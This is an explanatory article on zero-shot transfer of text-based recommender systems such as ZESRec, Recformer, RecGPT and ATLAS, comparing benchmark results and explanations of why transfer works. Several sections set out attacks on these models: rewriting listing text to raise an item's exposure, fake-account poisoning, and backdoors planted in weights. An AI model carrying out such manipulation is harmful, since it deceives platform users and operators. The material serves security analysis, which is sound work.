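# Zero-shot transfer of language-model recommenders across domains and its security implications

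## What zero-shot transfer means for a recommender

A recommender system is software that selects a few items to show each visitor to a shop, streaming service or news site whose catalogue is too large to browse. Most recommenders learn from interaction data, the records of which users clicked, bought or rated which items, and a model trained on one shop's records is normally useless in another shop. In *Zero-Shot Recommender Systems*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2021) proposed getting round this by describing every item by its text and using a pretrained language model to turn that text into numbers. The recommender can then rank a catalogue without having trained on any of its sales, which is called zero-shot transfer.

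Language models have since entered commercial recommendation. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey by Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), lists ByteDance's HLLM, Kuaishou's OneRec and Amazon's Rufus as examples. These companies have plenty of their own interaction data, so the deployments are not evidence about transfer. Researchers still disagree about why transfer works. Transfer also raises a security question, because sellers write much of the text that makes it possible. An attacker might be able to prepare a manipulation without any of the target platform's data.

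### How a recommender scores items

In the standard design, which Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Survey on Generative Recommendation*, the model represents each user and each item as a vector, a short list of numbers. The score of item *i* for user *u* is often the dot product of the two:

s(u, i) = **u** · **v**ᵢ = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d

The recommender computes this score for every candidate, sorts them, and shows the K highest, which are called the top-K list. Many models compute the user's vector from the items in the user's history instead of storing one. The simplest method is to average the item vectors. A new user therefore needs only a few purchases to get a vector.

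Whether a recommender can transfer to a new domain depends on how it represents items. An ID-based recommender stores a vector for each item number. Training adjusts these vectors until items score high for the people who bought them, without using any information about what the items are. If item 4,071 is a tent in an outdoor shop and a novel in a bookshop, the outdoor shop's model has either no vector for the novel or the tent's vector. According to *Where to Go Next for Recommender Systems?* (2023), pretrained ID models do not transfer because platforms do not share user or item numbers. A single shop has the same "cold-start" problem when it adds an item that nobody has bought yet, and moving a model to another shop creates this problem for the whole catalogue at once.

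A text-based recommender replaces the table with a function, **v**ᵢ = f(textᵢ). The function consists of a pretrained encoder, which turns text into a vector, and usually a small network that adapts that vector for recommendation. Any item with a description gets a vector, whichever shop sells it.

*ATLAS* (Shaik, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses both kinds of information. The model is trained on several domains, each a single platform or product category with its own users and items. In these source domains, half of each user's input comes from the network of who bought what, and the other half is the average of the text vectors of the user's items. In a target domain, where the model has had no training, the purchase-network half does not exist, so the model fills it with zeros and relies on the text.

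### A model for outdoor gear in a bookshop

Suppose a text-based model has learned from sales of outdoor gear and its vectors have only two coordinates (real ones have hundreds). The first is large for text about mountains and cold, the second for text about rivers and boats. The model now runs in a bookshop, with no further training. One customer has bought a history of Everest expeditions, which the encoder places at (0.8, 0.2), and a handbook of winter camping, at (0.6, 0.2). The average gives the user vector (0.7, 0.2). Three books are candidates:

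| Book | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Memoir of an alpinist | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.65 |
| Guide to canoe routes | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.32 |
| Pastry cookbook | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.09 |

With K = 2, the customer sees the memoir and the canoe guide, which are sensible recommendations even though the model was not trained on any book sales. We can't tell from the arithmetic why they are sensible. The model may have learned from gear sales that people stay with one kind of terrain, or the encoder may have already grouped all writing about mountains together, in which case the gear sales added little.

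In the same example, the model fails for a customer who has bought only pastry books. This customer's user vector is (0.1, 0.1), which gives scores of 0.10 for the memoir, 0.11 for the canoe guide and 0.02 for the cookbook. The model recommends the canoe guide because it learned its coordinates from gear sales, and none of them represents baking.

### Three uses of "zero-shot"

In the strictest sense of zero-shot transfer, the target platform supplies its catalogue text but no interaction data, as a shop would on its opening day. Ding and colleagues handle users with no history by using a dummy item in its place. Until they interact with items, all new users therefore have the same vector and see the same ranked list.

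More often, the model gets no training on the target domain but still reads its users' histories at run time, as in the bookshop. Shaik and colleagues allow target histories to be used for building a user's vector, but not for updating the model or choosing between versions of it. This distinction also matters for security, because the ranking depends on histories that an outsider usually cannot see, even though the model never trained on them.

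Many authors instead call a prompt zero-shot when it asks a language model to rank items from a written instruction with no worked examples. A prompt can meet this definition whether or not the model has trained on the domain. Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *C3H*, an attack on recommenders that process both text and images, report results under "zero-shot" and "few-shot" prompts. But they first trained the main model they attacked, VIP5, for 20 passes on each dataset used in its attacks. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Rankers for Recommender Systems*, call any model zero-shot if it has not trained on the target dataset, even when the prompt contains worked examples made from the user's own history.

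*Zero-shot transfer* means using a recommender in a target domain without training it on that domain's data, whether or not it reads histories there. A *zero-shot prompt* is an instruction without worked examples, and it does not imply an unseen domain. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a pretrained model on the target domain's data, after which using the model in that domain no longer counts as zero-shot transfer.

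### Measuring accuracy and exposure

Researchers usually test accuracy by hiding one item from each user's history and checking where the recommender ranks it. For example, the hidden items for four users might rank 1st, 3rd, 12th and 40th.

Hit rate (HR@K) is the share of users whose hidden item reaches the top K. Here HR@10 = 2/4 = 0.5.

NDCG@K also depends on how high the hidden item ranks. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Model Comparison and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2024) defines it, for one hidden item per user, as the average over users of 1/log₂(rank + 1), with 0 for any rank beyond K. Here NDCG@10 = (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.375.

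Both numbers depend heavily on how many items are ranked. Hou, Zhang and colleagues rank 20 candidates, the hidden item and 19 random ones. Random ordering would give an HR@10 of 0.5 and an NDCG@10 of about 0.23. Shaik and colleagues rank entire catalogues, some with hundreds of thousands of items. UniSRec, an earlier text-based recommender, appears in both papers without training on the target. Its NDCG@10 is 0.41 on video games with 20 candidates and 0.01 on digital music with the full catalogue. The product categories differ too, but a gap that large reflects the test more than the model, so scores from the two kinds of test are not directly comparable.

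Attackers care about an item's exposure rate, which is the share of all users whose top-K list contains it. If 30 of 1,000 users see the pastry cookbook, its exposure rate is 30/1,000 = 0.03. In a promotion attack, the attacker tries to raise this rate for one item, preferably without lowering hit rate or NDCG for ordinary users, since a general decline might alert the platform.

Papers use different names for exposure. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) calls the target item's exposure among genuine users "HR@K", although it measures promotion rather than accuracy. Starting exposure also varies. Guan and colleagues attack only items that the recommender did not already place prominently, and these start at zero exposure in their main tables. A percentage increase from zero is undefined, so the exposure rate itself is the figure to use.

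### What an attacker can see or change

An attack result means little without a description of what the attacker had access to. Four things matter, and being able to see each one is different from being able to change it.

| | Seeing it provides | Changing it means |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue text | Descriptions to run through a public encoder | Editing one's own listing |
| Interaction data | Material for a surrogate model, a stand-in on which to plan the attack | Registering fake accounts that click, rate or buy |
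| Model outputs | Feedback on whether a draft manipulation works | No direct means; outputs follow from the other three |
| Model weights | An exact calculation of how each edit moves a score | Planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour, before the platform adopts the model |

Catalogue text is the easiest data to get. Anyone can collect titles, descriptions and images from Amazon by browsing or crawling the site, as *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) points out. Only some interaction data is public. *IndirectAD* (2025), which describes an attack using fake accounts, assumes the attacker has some interaction records from the same platform or a closely related domain. It cites datasets from Amazon and the games shop Steam as evidence that this is realistic.

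The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025) describes access to a deployed model's weights as exceedingly rare. But a platform may build its recommender on an encoder that anyone can download, leaving only the parts it trained itself secret. Guan and colleagues rely on this in their attack. Their attacker never interacts with the victim recommender and plans the edit using public encoders, one of which also supplies the victim's image features.

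An attacker's access to outputs is harder to judge. An ordinary customer sees only their own top-K list. A trial-and-error attack needs repeated scores for many users, which is what *query access* means in practice. In *Beyond Covers and Titles*, a study of new uploads on short-video platforms, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) give their attacker 200 rounds of scoring on 500 stand-in users for each manipulation. They concede that real creators rarely have such access.

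The common label "black-box" means that an attacker has no access to the weights, but it doesn't specify whether the attacker can query the target. *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) describes some black-box attackers who query the target and others who train a surrogate instead. Guan and colleagues add the word "strict" for an attacker who has neither queries nor the victim's training data.

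### Fake users and edited listings

The older way to promote an item is to poison the interaction data. The attacker registers fake accounts and has each one rate or buy the target item, along with a few ordinary items for cover. This has no effect until the platform retrains on the polluted records, which shifts the item's vector towards the users the attacker wants to reach and disturbs other vectors. An outsider has few other ways to attack an ID-based recommender, because only interactions shape an item's vector. The attack costs money and leaves traces, so attackers have to limit both the number of fake accounts and the activity of each.

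With a text-based recommender, the seller writes the text that the model converts into the item's vector. Suppose the publisher of the pastry cookbook rewrites its description so that the encoder places the book at (0.8, 0.3) instead of (0.1, 0.1). Its score for the mountain reader rises from 0.09 to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, so it overtakes the canoe guide and enters the top-2 list. This requires no change to the model's weights and no fake customers, and it takes effect as soon as the platform encodes the new text. In *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that editing titles raised exposure several-fold on a text-based model called Recformer, while adding fake users barely changed it.

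A seller can edit only one listing, or a handful, and the text must still describe the product well enough to get past buyers and moderators. The gain from editing also depends on the customer's vector in the dot product. The cookbook's new position raises its score because this customer reads about mountains, and the publisher cannot directly see what customers read.

Zero-shot transfer makes fake accounts less effective relative to manipulated listing text. A design like that of Shaik and colleagues never trains on the target platform's data and uses each user's history only to compute that user's own vector. A fake account therefore changes only its own list, at least until the platform starts to fine-tune on its own users' records. Listing text affects the ranking from the first day.

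## The view that training on other domains teaches reusable patterns

One explanation of zero-shot transfer is that people shop in much the same way across domains. They buy variants of products they liked, and accessories after the main purchase. A model trained on millions of shopping histories can learn these patterns, and text vectors let it apply them to a catalogue that was not in its training data. On this view, the language model only supplies a common way to represent items, and the recommender learns what people buy next from the source domains.

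The best evidence that such knowledge can exist apart from any particular catalogue comes from a model trained without real products. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *One Sequential Recommendation Model Pretrained from Synthetic Priors Predicts Multiple Datasets*, trained SRPFN on 25.6 million artificial histories. Their program generates a graph of made-up items, with nested clusters and a few very popular items, and produces each history by a random walk over the graph. For a real dataset, SRPFN receives a numerical summary of which items people bought together and in what order, and it ranks candidates with its weights unchanged. It beat six recommenders on every measure for Amazon's beauty, toy and sports products and for the review site Yelp, although those six were trained on the dataset being tested. With 100 candidates per user, it placed the right beauty product in the top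 10 for 54% of users, against 49% for the best of the six. On a fifth dataset, of music listening, it roughly matched the best of them.

SRPFN does not perform zero-shot transfer, because it needs the target's interaction data to describe the items, and a new shop has none. A text-based recommender has to infer from descriptions alone how items are related. The reusable-pattern view therefore depends on a second claim, that people buy items in sequence when the items' texts are related in a certain way.

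### Freezing a sequence model and moving it

Ding and colleagues built the first system on this idea, ZESRec, in 2021. It works as follows.

1. The language model BERT turns the description of item *j* into a vector, and a one-layer network adapts it for recommendation. The result is **m**ⱼ.
2. During training, the item's working vector is **v**ⱼ = **m**ⱼ + **ε**ⱼ, where **ε**ⱼ is a correction for that one item.
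3. A sequence model reads the vectors of a user's items in order and outputs **n**. Training adds a correction here too, which gives the user vector **u** = **n** + **ξ**.
4. The probability that the user picks item *j* next is exp(**u** · **v**ⱼ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all items.

Training on the source domain minimises

L = −Σ log P(actual next item) + (λ_u/2) Σ ‖**u** − **n**‖² + (λ_v/2) Σ ‖**v** − **m**‖²

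The first term rewards correct predictions, and the other two keep the corrections small. The corrections capture what is specific to the source domain. If a product sells far better than its description suggests, its own **ε** can account for that without distorting the network that all items share. In the target domain, Ding and colleagues drop both corrections, freeze everything else and rank the items in the new catalogue.

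They tested three pairs of domains with no users or items in common. In the first, the model trained on Amazon's Grocery and Gourmet Food category and was tested on Prime Pantry, which also sells food. The other two pairs came from Microsoft News. In one, the model trained on sports news without the articles on American professional football (NFL), then ranked those articles. The other did the same with college sports (NCAA). The table gives NDCG@20. The middle column shows a control with no recommendation training, which averages the BERT vectors of a user's history and picks the items closest to that average.

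| Target domain | Best ZESRec version | Closest text, no training | Best model trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Pantry | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.045 |
| NCAA news, first day | 0.030 | 0.016 | 0.068 |
| NFL news, first day | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.052 |
| NCAA news, whole week | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| NFL news, whole week | 0.018 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The gap between the first two columns of figures is what source training added. On the first day, it nearly doubled accuracy for college sport, improved it by an eighth for groceries and made no difference for the NFL. The whole-week results look far better. Ding and colleagues attribute this to news dating quickly, which makes models fitted to old clicks less accurate, but that doesn't seem to be the only difference between the two tests. The week includes the first day, when the target-trained model scored 0.052 on the NFL. If a seventh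 of the week's clicks fell on that day, that score alone would raise the weekly average to about 0.007, but the table gives 0.002. The first-day figures are therefore the safer guide.

ZESRec was more clearly useful to a shop with very little data. On Prime Pantry and the first day of college sport, almost none of the models trained on up to 10,000 target interactions matched it.

Ding and colleagues also looked for these patterns by matching customers with similar vectors across the two food shops. One grocery customer had bought sugary snacks and tea, and then a herbal tea. ZESRec recommended a herbal tea to the matching Pantry customer, who had bought energy bars and black tea, and the customer bought it next. In the second pair, the grocery customer had bought several flavours of one coconut water, and ZESRec correctly predicted that the Pantry customer would buy a second flavour of a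 juice they had bought before. The tea example fits the reusable-pattern view, but the juice example fits it no better than the alternative, since two flavours of one juice have almost the same description. Both pairs come from users for whom ZESRec had predicted correctly, so they can't show how common such patterns are.

### How closely to tie the model to the text

The next systems differed mainly in how strongly an item's text determines its vector. UniSRec, from *Towards Universal Sequence Representation Learning for Recommender Systems* (2022), keeps the text vectors but passes them through a learned rescaling and a set of small adaptor networks, and trains on histories from several domains at once. In *Learning Vector-Quantized Item Representation for Transferable Sequential Recommenders* (2023), Hou, McAuley and colleagues called this link between text and vector "too tight". A model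 of this kind may recommend items just because their wording is similar, and it picks up every difference in how listings are written across product categories.

Their own model, VQ-Rec, uses the text only to assign each item a code, a list of index numbers. It then learns a vector for each index and averages the vectors in an item's code to get the item's vector. This worked well after fine-tuning, but without fine-tuning the hit rate at 10 fell from 0.124 to 0.026 on Amazon's office products and from 0.156 to 0.020 on a British online retailer. Hou, McAuley and colleagues also found that on three of six targets, UniSRec did worse with its multi-domain training than without it, even after fine-tuning.

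Li, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Text Is All You Need*, took the opposite approach with Recformer. Zhang and colleagues later raised items' exposure in this model by editing their titles. Earlier systems used one network to encode each item and another to read the sequence. Recformer instead writes the whole history as one text, listing each item's attribute names and values (title, brand, category) with the newest item first, and feeds it to Longformer, a language model for long documents. The model can therefore compare single words across purchases, such as a colour that recurs in the titles. The same network encodes each candidate item as a one-item history, and the candidate's score is the cosine similarity between its encoding and that of the user's history. In pretraining, the model learned to fill in hidden words and to pick the item a user chose next. Li and colleagues pretrained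 it on seven Amazon categories and tested it on six others.

Li and colleagues report that Recformer improves zero-shot NDCG@10 by 39.78% over UniSRec and ZESRec, which were also used without fine-tuning. They compared Recformer separately with the average of three ID-based models trained on the full target-domain data, and report that it was ahead in one category, industrial and scientific supplies.

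Another result from Li and colleagues fits poorly with the reusable-pattern view. On most targets, zero-shot accuracy peaked after about 4,000 training steps, and more training tended to lower it. At 64 histories per step, the model had by then seen roughly 256,000 of the 3.5 million available. If it were learning general shopping behaviour from source histories, training on the remaining 3.2 million should have helped. Li and colleagues suggest that Longformer already understood language well enough, and that further training may overfit to vocabulary specific to the source categories.

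Later tests of Recformer disagree. In *MergeRec*, Kim, Moon and colleagues (2026) found that across eight Amazon categories, the base version's hit rate without fine-tuning was on average 75% of its hit rate after fine-tuning. For the large version, it was 59%. Kang and colleagues found Recformer much weaker. With 100 candidates, it put the right item first for 4% to 7% of users, while ranking items by their sales in the target domain did so for 10% to 16%.

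The difference in test method does not seem to explain this. On scientific supplies, Li and colleagues' result implies that the right item ranked in the top 10 of 5,327 for at least 8% of users. Kang and colleagues' test compared the right item with 99 random competitors, which would rarely include the few items ranked above it. The right item should therefore have come first for about 7% of users, but it did so for 4.5%. Kang and colleagues may have prepared the data or run the published model differently, so a weak score for a downloaded model is not firm evidence against transfer.

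Kim and colleagues also provide support for the view. They fine-tuned separate copies of Recformer on five Amazon categories and merged them by adding a weighted sum of the changes to the original weights:

θ_merged = θ_base + Σ w_k (θ_k − θ_base)

On three unseen categories, the merged model reached an average hit rate at 10 of 0.108. Recformer scored 0.106 after fine-tuning on 5% of the target category's users and 0.112 after fine-tuning on 10%. Training on five other categories therefore worked about as well as fine-tuning on a small sample of the target category's users.

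### More source data, better transfer

*RecGPT* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) applies the training method behind large language models, predicting the next token over a very large body of data. RecGPT cuts each item's text vector into four pieces and rounds each piece to one of 15,360 symbols, so items from every shop are represented by four symbols from the same set. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, takes a user's history as a string of these symbols and predicts the next four. Because rounding loses detail, the transformer also receives the unrounded vectors. A final search considers only symbol strings that belong to items in the target domain's catalogue.

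Jiang and colleagues trained RecGPT on 132 million interactions from eleven Amazon categories, then tested it on three other Amazon categories, Yelp, Google Maps reviews from Washington State and the games shop Steam. They compared it with nine recommenders that each had 10% of the target's data. On office products, RecGPT's hit rate at 5 was 0.030, against 0.006 for the best of the nine, and on Yelp it was 0.017 against 0.012. RecGPT scored lower than the best baseline on Washington (0.013 against 0.015) and Steam (0.125 against 0.137). Recommenders with a tenth of the usual data are weak baselines, but they are a realistic comparison for a young platform.

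Jiang and colleagues also trained versions of RecGPT on 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the source data. Zero-shot accuracy rose with the amount of data in every test domain, with the largest jump between 10% and 25%. The text encoder was the same each time, so the improvement must come from the training that followed. This supports the reusable-pattern view more strongly than any comparison between rival systems, where the training data usually differ as well. Recformer, for example, had about three times as many pretraining sequences as UniSRec by Jiang and colleagues' count, which may account for part of its 39.78% gain. However, RecGPT has to learn what its symbols mean before it can use them, so some of the improvement from extra data may reflect that learning rather than reusable patterns.

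On office products, RecGPT ranked the right item in the top 3 for 2.93% of users and in the top 5 for 2.99%. Its NDCG@5 of 0.0290 means that almost all of these successes were in first place. A model that had learned general patterns in what people want next would normally also rank the right item second to fifth for many users. RecGPT may be succeeding mainly where the next purchase has nearly the same description as an earlier one. This is only a suspicion, because the search over symbol strings could also produce this pattern.

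### Making the source domains look alike

ATLAS, which Shaik and colleagues published in August 2026, goes furthest in trying to isolate what domains have in common. It trains on five Amazon domains (beauty, automotive, films and television, video games, electronics) and removes what distinguishes them, on the theory that what is left will also apply to a sixth domain.

Sentence-BERT, a pretrained encoder that stays frozen, turns each item's title and description into 384 numbers. A small network shared by all domains maps these to the item's final vector, and a second shared network does the same for users. Training then minimises a weighted sum:

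L = λ₁L_rank + λ₂L_domain + λ₃L_shape + λ₄L_code + λ₅L_stability

*L_rank* is the ordinary recommendation objective. For a user **u**, a purchased item **v**⁺ and random other items **v**⁻ from the same domain, it is

−log [ exp(**u** · **v**⁺) / (exp(**u** · **v**⁺) + Σ exp(**u** · **v**⁻)) ]

which falls as the purchased item's score rises above the others.

*L_domain* trains two networks with opposing goals. One learns to predict an item's domain from its vector, while the item network learns to produce vectors that make the prediction fail. If the item network succeeds, the vectors for a car part and a lipstick no longer sit in separate regions just because their listings use different words.

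*L_shape* does something similar for users. No user in one domain corresponds to a particular user in another, so ATLAS compares the distances between users within each domain. Suppose three beauty customers are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 apart, and three electronics customers are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 apart. The mean squared difference between the sorted lists is ((0.1 − 0.2)² + (0.5 − 0.5)² + (0.9 − 0.6)²)/3 = 0.033, and training reduces this number towards zero.

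*L_code* trains a form of rounding. ATLAS replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, then uses a second codebook to approximate the remainder, and a third to approximate what still remains, adding each result to the first entry. This discards small differences that may be specific to one domain. In a new domain, it also moves unfamiliar vectors towards regions covered in training. *L_stability* stands for a few minor terms that keep training steady.

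Removing parts of the model made it perform worse. On books, the hit rate at 10 was 0.0020 with *L_rank* alone and 0.0055 with the full objective. The rounding raised the average over all ten test domains from 0.0041 to 0.0064.

### ATLAS on ten unseen domains

The table shows how many users in every 10,000 had the hidden item in their top 10 when each model ranked the whole catalogue. "Best rival" is the best of four other zero-shot methods: ZESRec, UniSRec, VQ-Rec and LLM-RecG, which is designed to correct for differences in wording between domains. The chance column is calculated from the size of each catalogue.

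| Target domain | Chance | ATLAS, zero-shot | Best rival, zero-shot | ATLAS, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital music | 7 | 173 | 206 (UniSRec) | 297 |
| Appliances | 5 | 113 | 92 (VQ-Rec) | 442 |
| Software | 2 | 73 | 53 (LLM-RecG) | 601 |
| Arts and crafts | 1 | 67 | 43 (VQ-Rec) | 94 |
| Musical instruments | 1 | 61 | 39 (VQ-Rec) | 331 |
| Books | 0.3 | 55 | 29 (UniSRec) | 103 |
| Baby products | 1 | 42 | 29 (VQ-Rec) | 77 |
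| Office products | 0.7 | 26 | 30 (UniSRec) | 144 |
| Mobile phones | 0.8 | 23 | 13 (VQ-Rec) | 75 |
| Pet supplies | 0.7 | 9 | 19 (VQ-Rec) | 197 |

ATLAS leads in seven of the ten domains and is far above chance in all of them. However, its lead over UniSRec could be due to chance, since a significance test across the ten domains gave p = 0.13 for hit rate. Some domains are also small. Digital music has 1,465 users, and UniSRec wins there by a margin of about five users.

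Fine-tuning makes a much larger difference than the choice of zero-shot method. Averaged over the ten domains, frozen ATLAS reaches 64 users in 10,000 and fine-tuned ATLAS reaches 236. Zero-shot transfer keeps 71% of the fine-tuned score for arts and crafts, 12% for software and under 5% for pet supplies. Training on the five source domains evidently teaches much of what matters in some domains and almost nothing relevant to others.

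PrepRec, from *A Pre-trained Sequential Recommendation Framework* (2024), uses no text and represents items by how their popularity changes over time. In Shaik and colleagues' results, it beats zero-shot ATLAS in eight of the ten domains, though the comparison was unequal because they trained PrepRec separately for each pair of source and target domains. The result still suggests that some of what transfers between domains is unrelated to what the items are.

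Shaik and colleagues also compared ATLAS with recommenders in which a language model scores each candidate. Scoring a whole catalogue this way is too slow, so every method ranked 20 items, and random guessing would put the right one first 5% of the time. In digital music, ATLAS ranked the right item first for 26% of users, compared with 19% for BigRec, the stronger of the two language-model methods with results for every domain. BigRec beat ATLAS by one to three percentage points on baby products, office products and musical instruments. The language-model methods date from 2023 to 2025, so the comparison does not show how ATLAS would perform against the much larger models now available.

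The most direct test of the reusable-pattern view varies the number of source domains. When trained only on films and television, ATLAS had a high hit rate on films (0.236) but was close to chance on mobile phones and office products. Increasing the number of sources from one to five raised its score on digital music from 28 to 173 users in 10,000 and on books from 2 to 55. So a model can become very good at reading histories in one domain while learning almost nothing it can use elsewhere, and training on several domains teaches it something more general. Shaik and colleagues credit the variety of the sources, but the number of users also grew, from 0.7 million to 2.8 million. Also, *L_domain* and *L_shape* have nothing to compare when there is only one source, which disables much of the training objective.

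The ATLAS paper describes its result as transfer without "language-model pretraining". That is true of the part of ATLAS that the researchers trained, but every item vector starts from Sentence-BERT, a pretrained language model. The paper's comparison also lacks the control that Ding and colleagues ran, which ranks items using only the frozen text vectors. Without that control, readers can't tell how much of ATLAS's accuracy comes from Sentence-BERT alone.

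### What has to be similar between domains

All these designs need the source and target to describe products in overlapping language. Ding and colleagues say their model can move to a dataset "with a similar NL [natural-language] vocabulary". An encoder trained on general text relaxes this requirement because it places "sofa" near "couch", but the network on top has learned to use only the embedding directions that mattered in the source. This is why the pastry customer in the outdoor-gear example got poor recommendations.

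Similar language is not enough if people behave differently. Someone who buys coffee will probably buy coffee again, while someone who buys a mattress will not want another for years. The theorem that Shaik and colleagues use to justify *L_domain* makes the problem precise. Leaving out a term for sample size, it bounds a model's error in the target domain by

error_target ≤ error_source + ½ · distance + λ

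Here *distance* measures how easily a classifier can tell the two domains apart, and λ is the lowest combined error a single model could achieve on both. Making the domains look alike reduces the distance but cannot reduce λ, which is large when the same relation between texts indicates that a customer will buy again in one domain, such as coffee, but already has one in the other, such as mattresses. Alignment might even increase the error, because a model that cannot tell mattresses from coffee cannot treat them differently.

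ATLAS also reduces the distance only among its five source domains. It doesn't train on the target domain, so it relies on new domains resembling the ones it has aligned. The comparison of user distances gives only a lower bound on the true difference in shape between two groups of users, and two differently arranged groups can have identical lists of distances.

The published tests make these assumptions easier to meet than they would be in practice. ATLAS's fifteen domains are all categories of Amazon reviews, with the same listing format and review system. ZESRec's news experiments use only the sports pages of one site. The main exception is RecGPT's tests on Yelp, Google Maps and Steam. Its clear lead over models trained on a tenth of the target domain's data shrank on Yelp and disappeared on the other two.

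## The view that language models already encode preferences

A rival explanation is that the language model itself already encodes preferences. People list favourite films on forums, compare novels in reviews and ask strangers to recommend something similar. A model pretrained on this text may have learned which items appeal to the same people before it processes any purchase records. If so, training on source domains adds little, and a new shop could rank its catalogue using the pretrained encoder's vectors directly.

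Part of this view is uncontroversial. Any good encoder gives two books about Everest similar vectors because their descriptions are similar, and people who buy one often buy the other. The stronger claim is that the vectors also reflect shared tastes that are not mentioned in the descriptions, such as readers of mountaineering memoirs tending to like a certain kind of crime novel.

### Language models as rankers

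Sileo, Vossen and Raymaekers (2021), in *Zero-Shot Recommendation as Language Modeling*, tested the idea on MovieLens-1M, a public set of a million film ratings. They found that many Reddit comments that mention films simply list titles. A language model trained on web pages should therefore assign a higher probability to a list whose films appeal to the same people. They gave GPT-2 a list of five films that a user had rated highly, added a candidate film at the end, and used the probability of the resulting text as the candidate's score.

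Each test user had five candidates, one they had liked and four they had disliked, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Sileo and colleagues compared GPT-2 with matrix factorisation, a standard ID-based method, which they trained on the ratings of more and more users. The smaller GPT-2 did better until matrix factorisation had ratings from about 50 users, and a version three times the size did better until about 100. Text alone was thus roughly as useful as the ratings of a hundred people, which would help a shop only in its first days. Some of that advantage came from learning which films are popular rather than from individual taste, since GPT-2 beat chance even when the list of liked films was empty.

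Later models can follow a written instruction to rank. In LLMRank, which Hou, Zhang and colleagues tested in 2023, GPT-3.5 receives the titles of the items in a user's history and of 20 candidates, then ranks the candidates. The table gives NDCG@10, on which a random ordering scores about 0.23.

| Method | MovieLens-1M | Video games |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (counts shared words) | 0.179 | 0.346 |
| UniSRec, no target training | 0.267 | 0.407 |
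| GPT-3.5, best prompt | 0.458 | 0.535 |
| Popularity in the target domain | 0.523 | 0.530 |
| SASRec, an ID-based sequence model trained on the target | 0.789 | 0.759 |

The film column is good evidence that pretraining helps. Film titles reveal little about the films, so matching words does worse than chance and UniSRec barely beats chance. GPT-3.5 did far better with the same titles, so it must have used information about the films from its pretraining.

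GPT-3.5 still did worse on films than a list of the most popular titles, and it tended to rank popular items high. It did use the user's history, since accuracy fell when Hou, Zhang and colleagues replaced the history with random items. But shuffling the history made almost no difference, and lengthening it from 5 items to 50 lowered accuracy. GPT-3.5 was treating the history as a loose set of likes. The reusable-pattern view involves a different skill, because there the order of purchases carries much of the information.

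A harder test drew its candidates from the top picks of seven recommenders, so most were plausible. GPT-3.5 beat ranking by popularity on both datasets, with an NDCG@10 of 0.069 against 0.041 on films and 0.028 against 0.023 on games. SASRec remained ahead, at 0.105 and 0.040. The language models tested are now several generations old. In a small test on 200 users, GPT-4 already scored 0.63 on games, against 0.50 for GPT-3.5, though it was no better on films.

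### A linear map from text to behaviour

A prompt shows only what a model can express in an answer. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Representations Can Be What Recommenders Need*, looked for preference information in the vectors themselves. A frozen language model turns each item's title into a vector **z**ᵢ, and the user's vector **z**_u is the average over the items in their history. Training adjusts a single matrix W, and the score is

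s(u, i) = cos(W**z**_u, W**z**ᵢ)

where the cosine is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1. The matrix can stretch, shrink and mix the coordinates, but it does the same to every item. It has no way to store a separate correction for one film, as ZESRec does with its **ε**. If the mapped vectors predict purchases well, most of the necessary information must already have been in **z**.

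Suppose an encoder gives books two coordinates, one for mountains and one for humour. A customer has bought a comic novel set in the Alps, at (0.8, 0.6). The candidates are an alpinist's memoir at (0.9, 0.1) and a comic novel about office life at (0.1, 0.7). Their raw cosine similarities to the purchased book are 0.86 and 0.71, so the memoir ranks first. If sales show that readers choose books more for humour than for setting, training might produce a matrix W that multiplies the first coordinate by 0.2 and leaves the second unchanged. The similarities become 0.69 and 0.97, and the office novel ranks first. W can make this change only because the encoder already represents humour. If all three books had the same humour coordinate, no W could have used humour to distinguish the comic novels from the memoir.

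Sheng and colleagues trained such matrices on three Amazon categories. They hid 30% of each user's purchases and measured recall@20, the share of hidden purchases that appear in the model's top 20 recommendations. LightGCN, in the last row, is an ID-based model that refines its vectors using the network of who bought what.

| Method | Films and TV | Video games | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, no training | 0.055 | 0.088 | 0.043 |
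| Linear map on BERT | 0.042 | 0.052 | 0.023 |
| Linear map on Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 0.103 | 0.125 | 0.066 |
| Linear map on SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 0.115 | 0.137 | 0.074 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.057 | 0.032 | 0.044 |
| LightGCN | 0.085 | 0.101 | 0.072 |

With a recent encoder, one matrix was enough to beat LightGCN, which learns a separate vector for every user and item. The training was the same for every encoder, yet Llama 2's recall was more than twice BERT's in all three categories. Accuracy also rose as Llama 2 grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Sheng and colleagues conclude that preference information is implicit in language models and that only recent ones encode it well.

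Larger encoders also produce longer vectors, which give W more weights to adjust, so part of their advantage in this comparison might come from the fitting. *Bridging Language and Items for Retrieval and Recommendation* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by compressing the vectors from eleven encoders to the same length before training a linear layer on six datasets. Larger encoders still did better. In one family, the average score rose from 0.027 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.036 at 8 billion. The advantage disappeared when a transformer trained on purchase sequences replaced the linear layer, with all three sizes in that family scoring about 0.042. A powerful recommender can apparently learn from interaction data what a small encoder leaves out.

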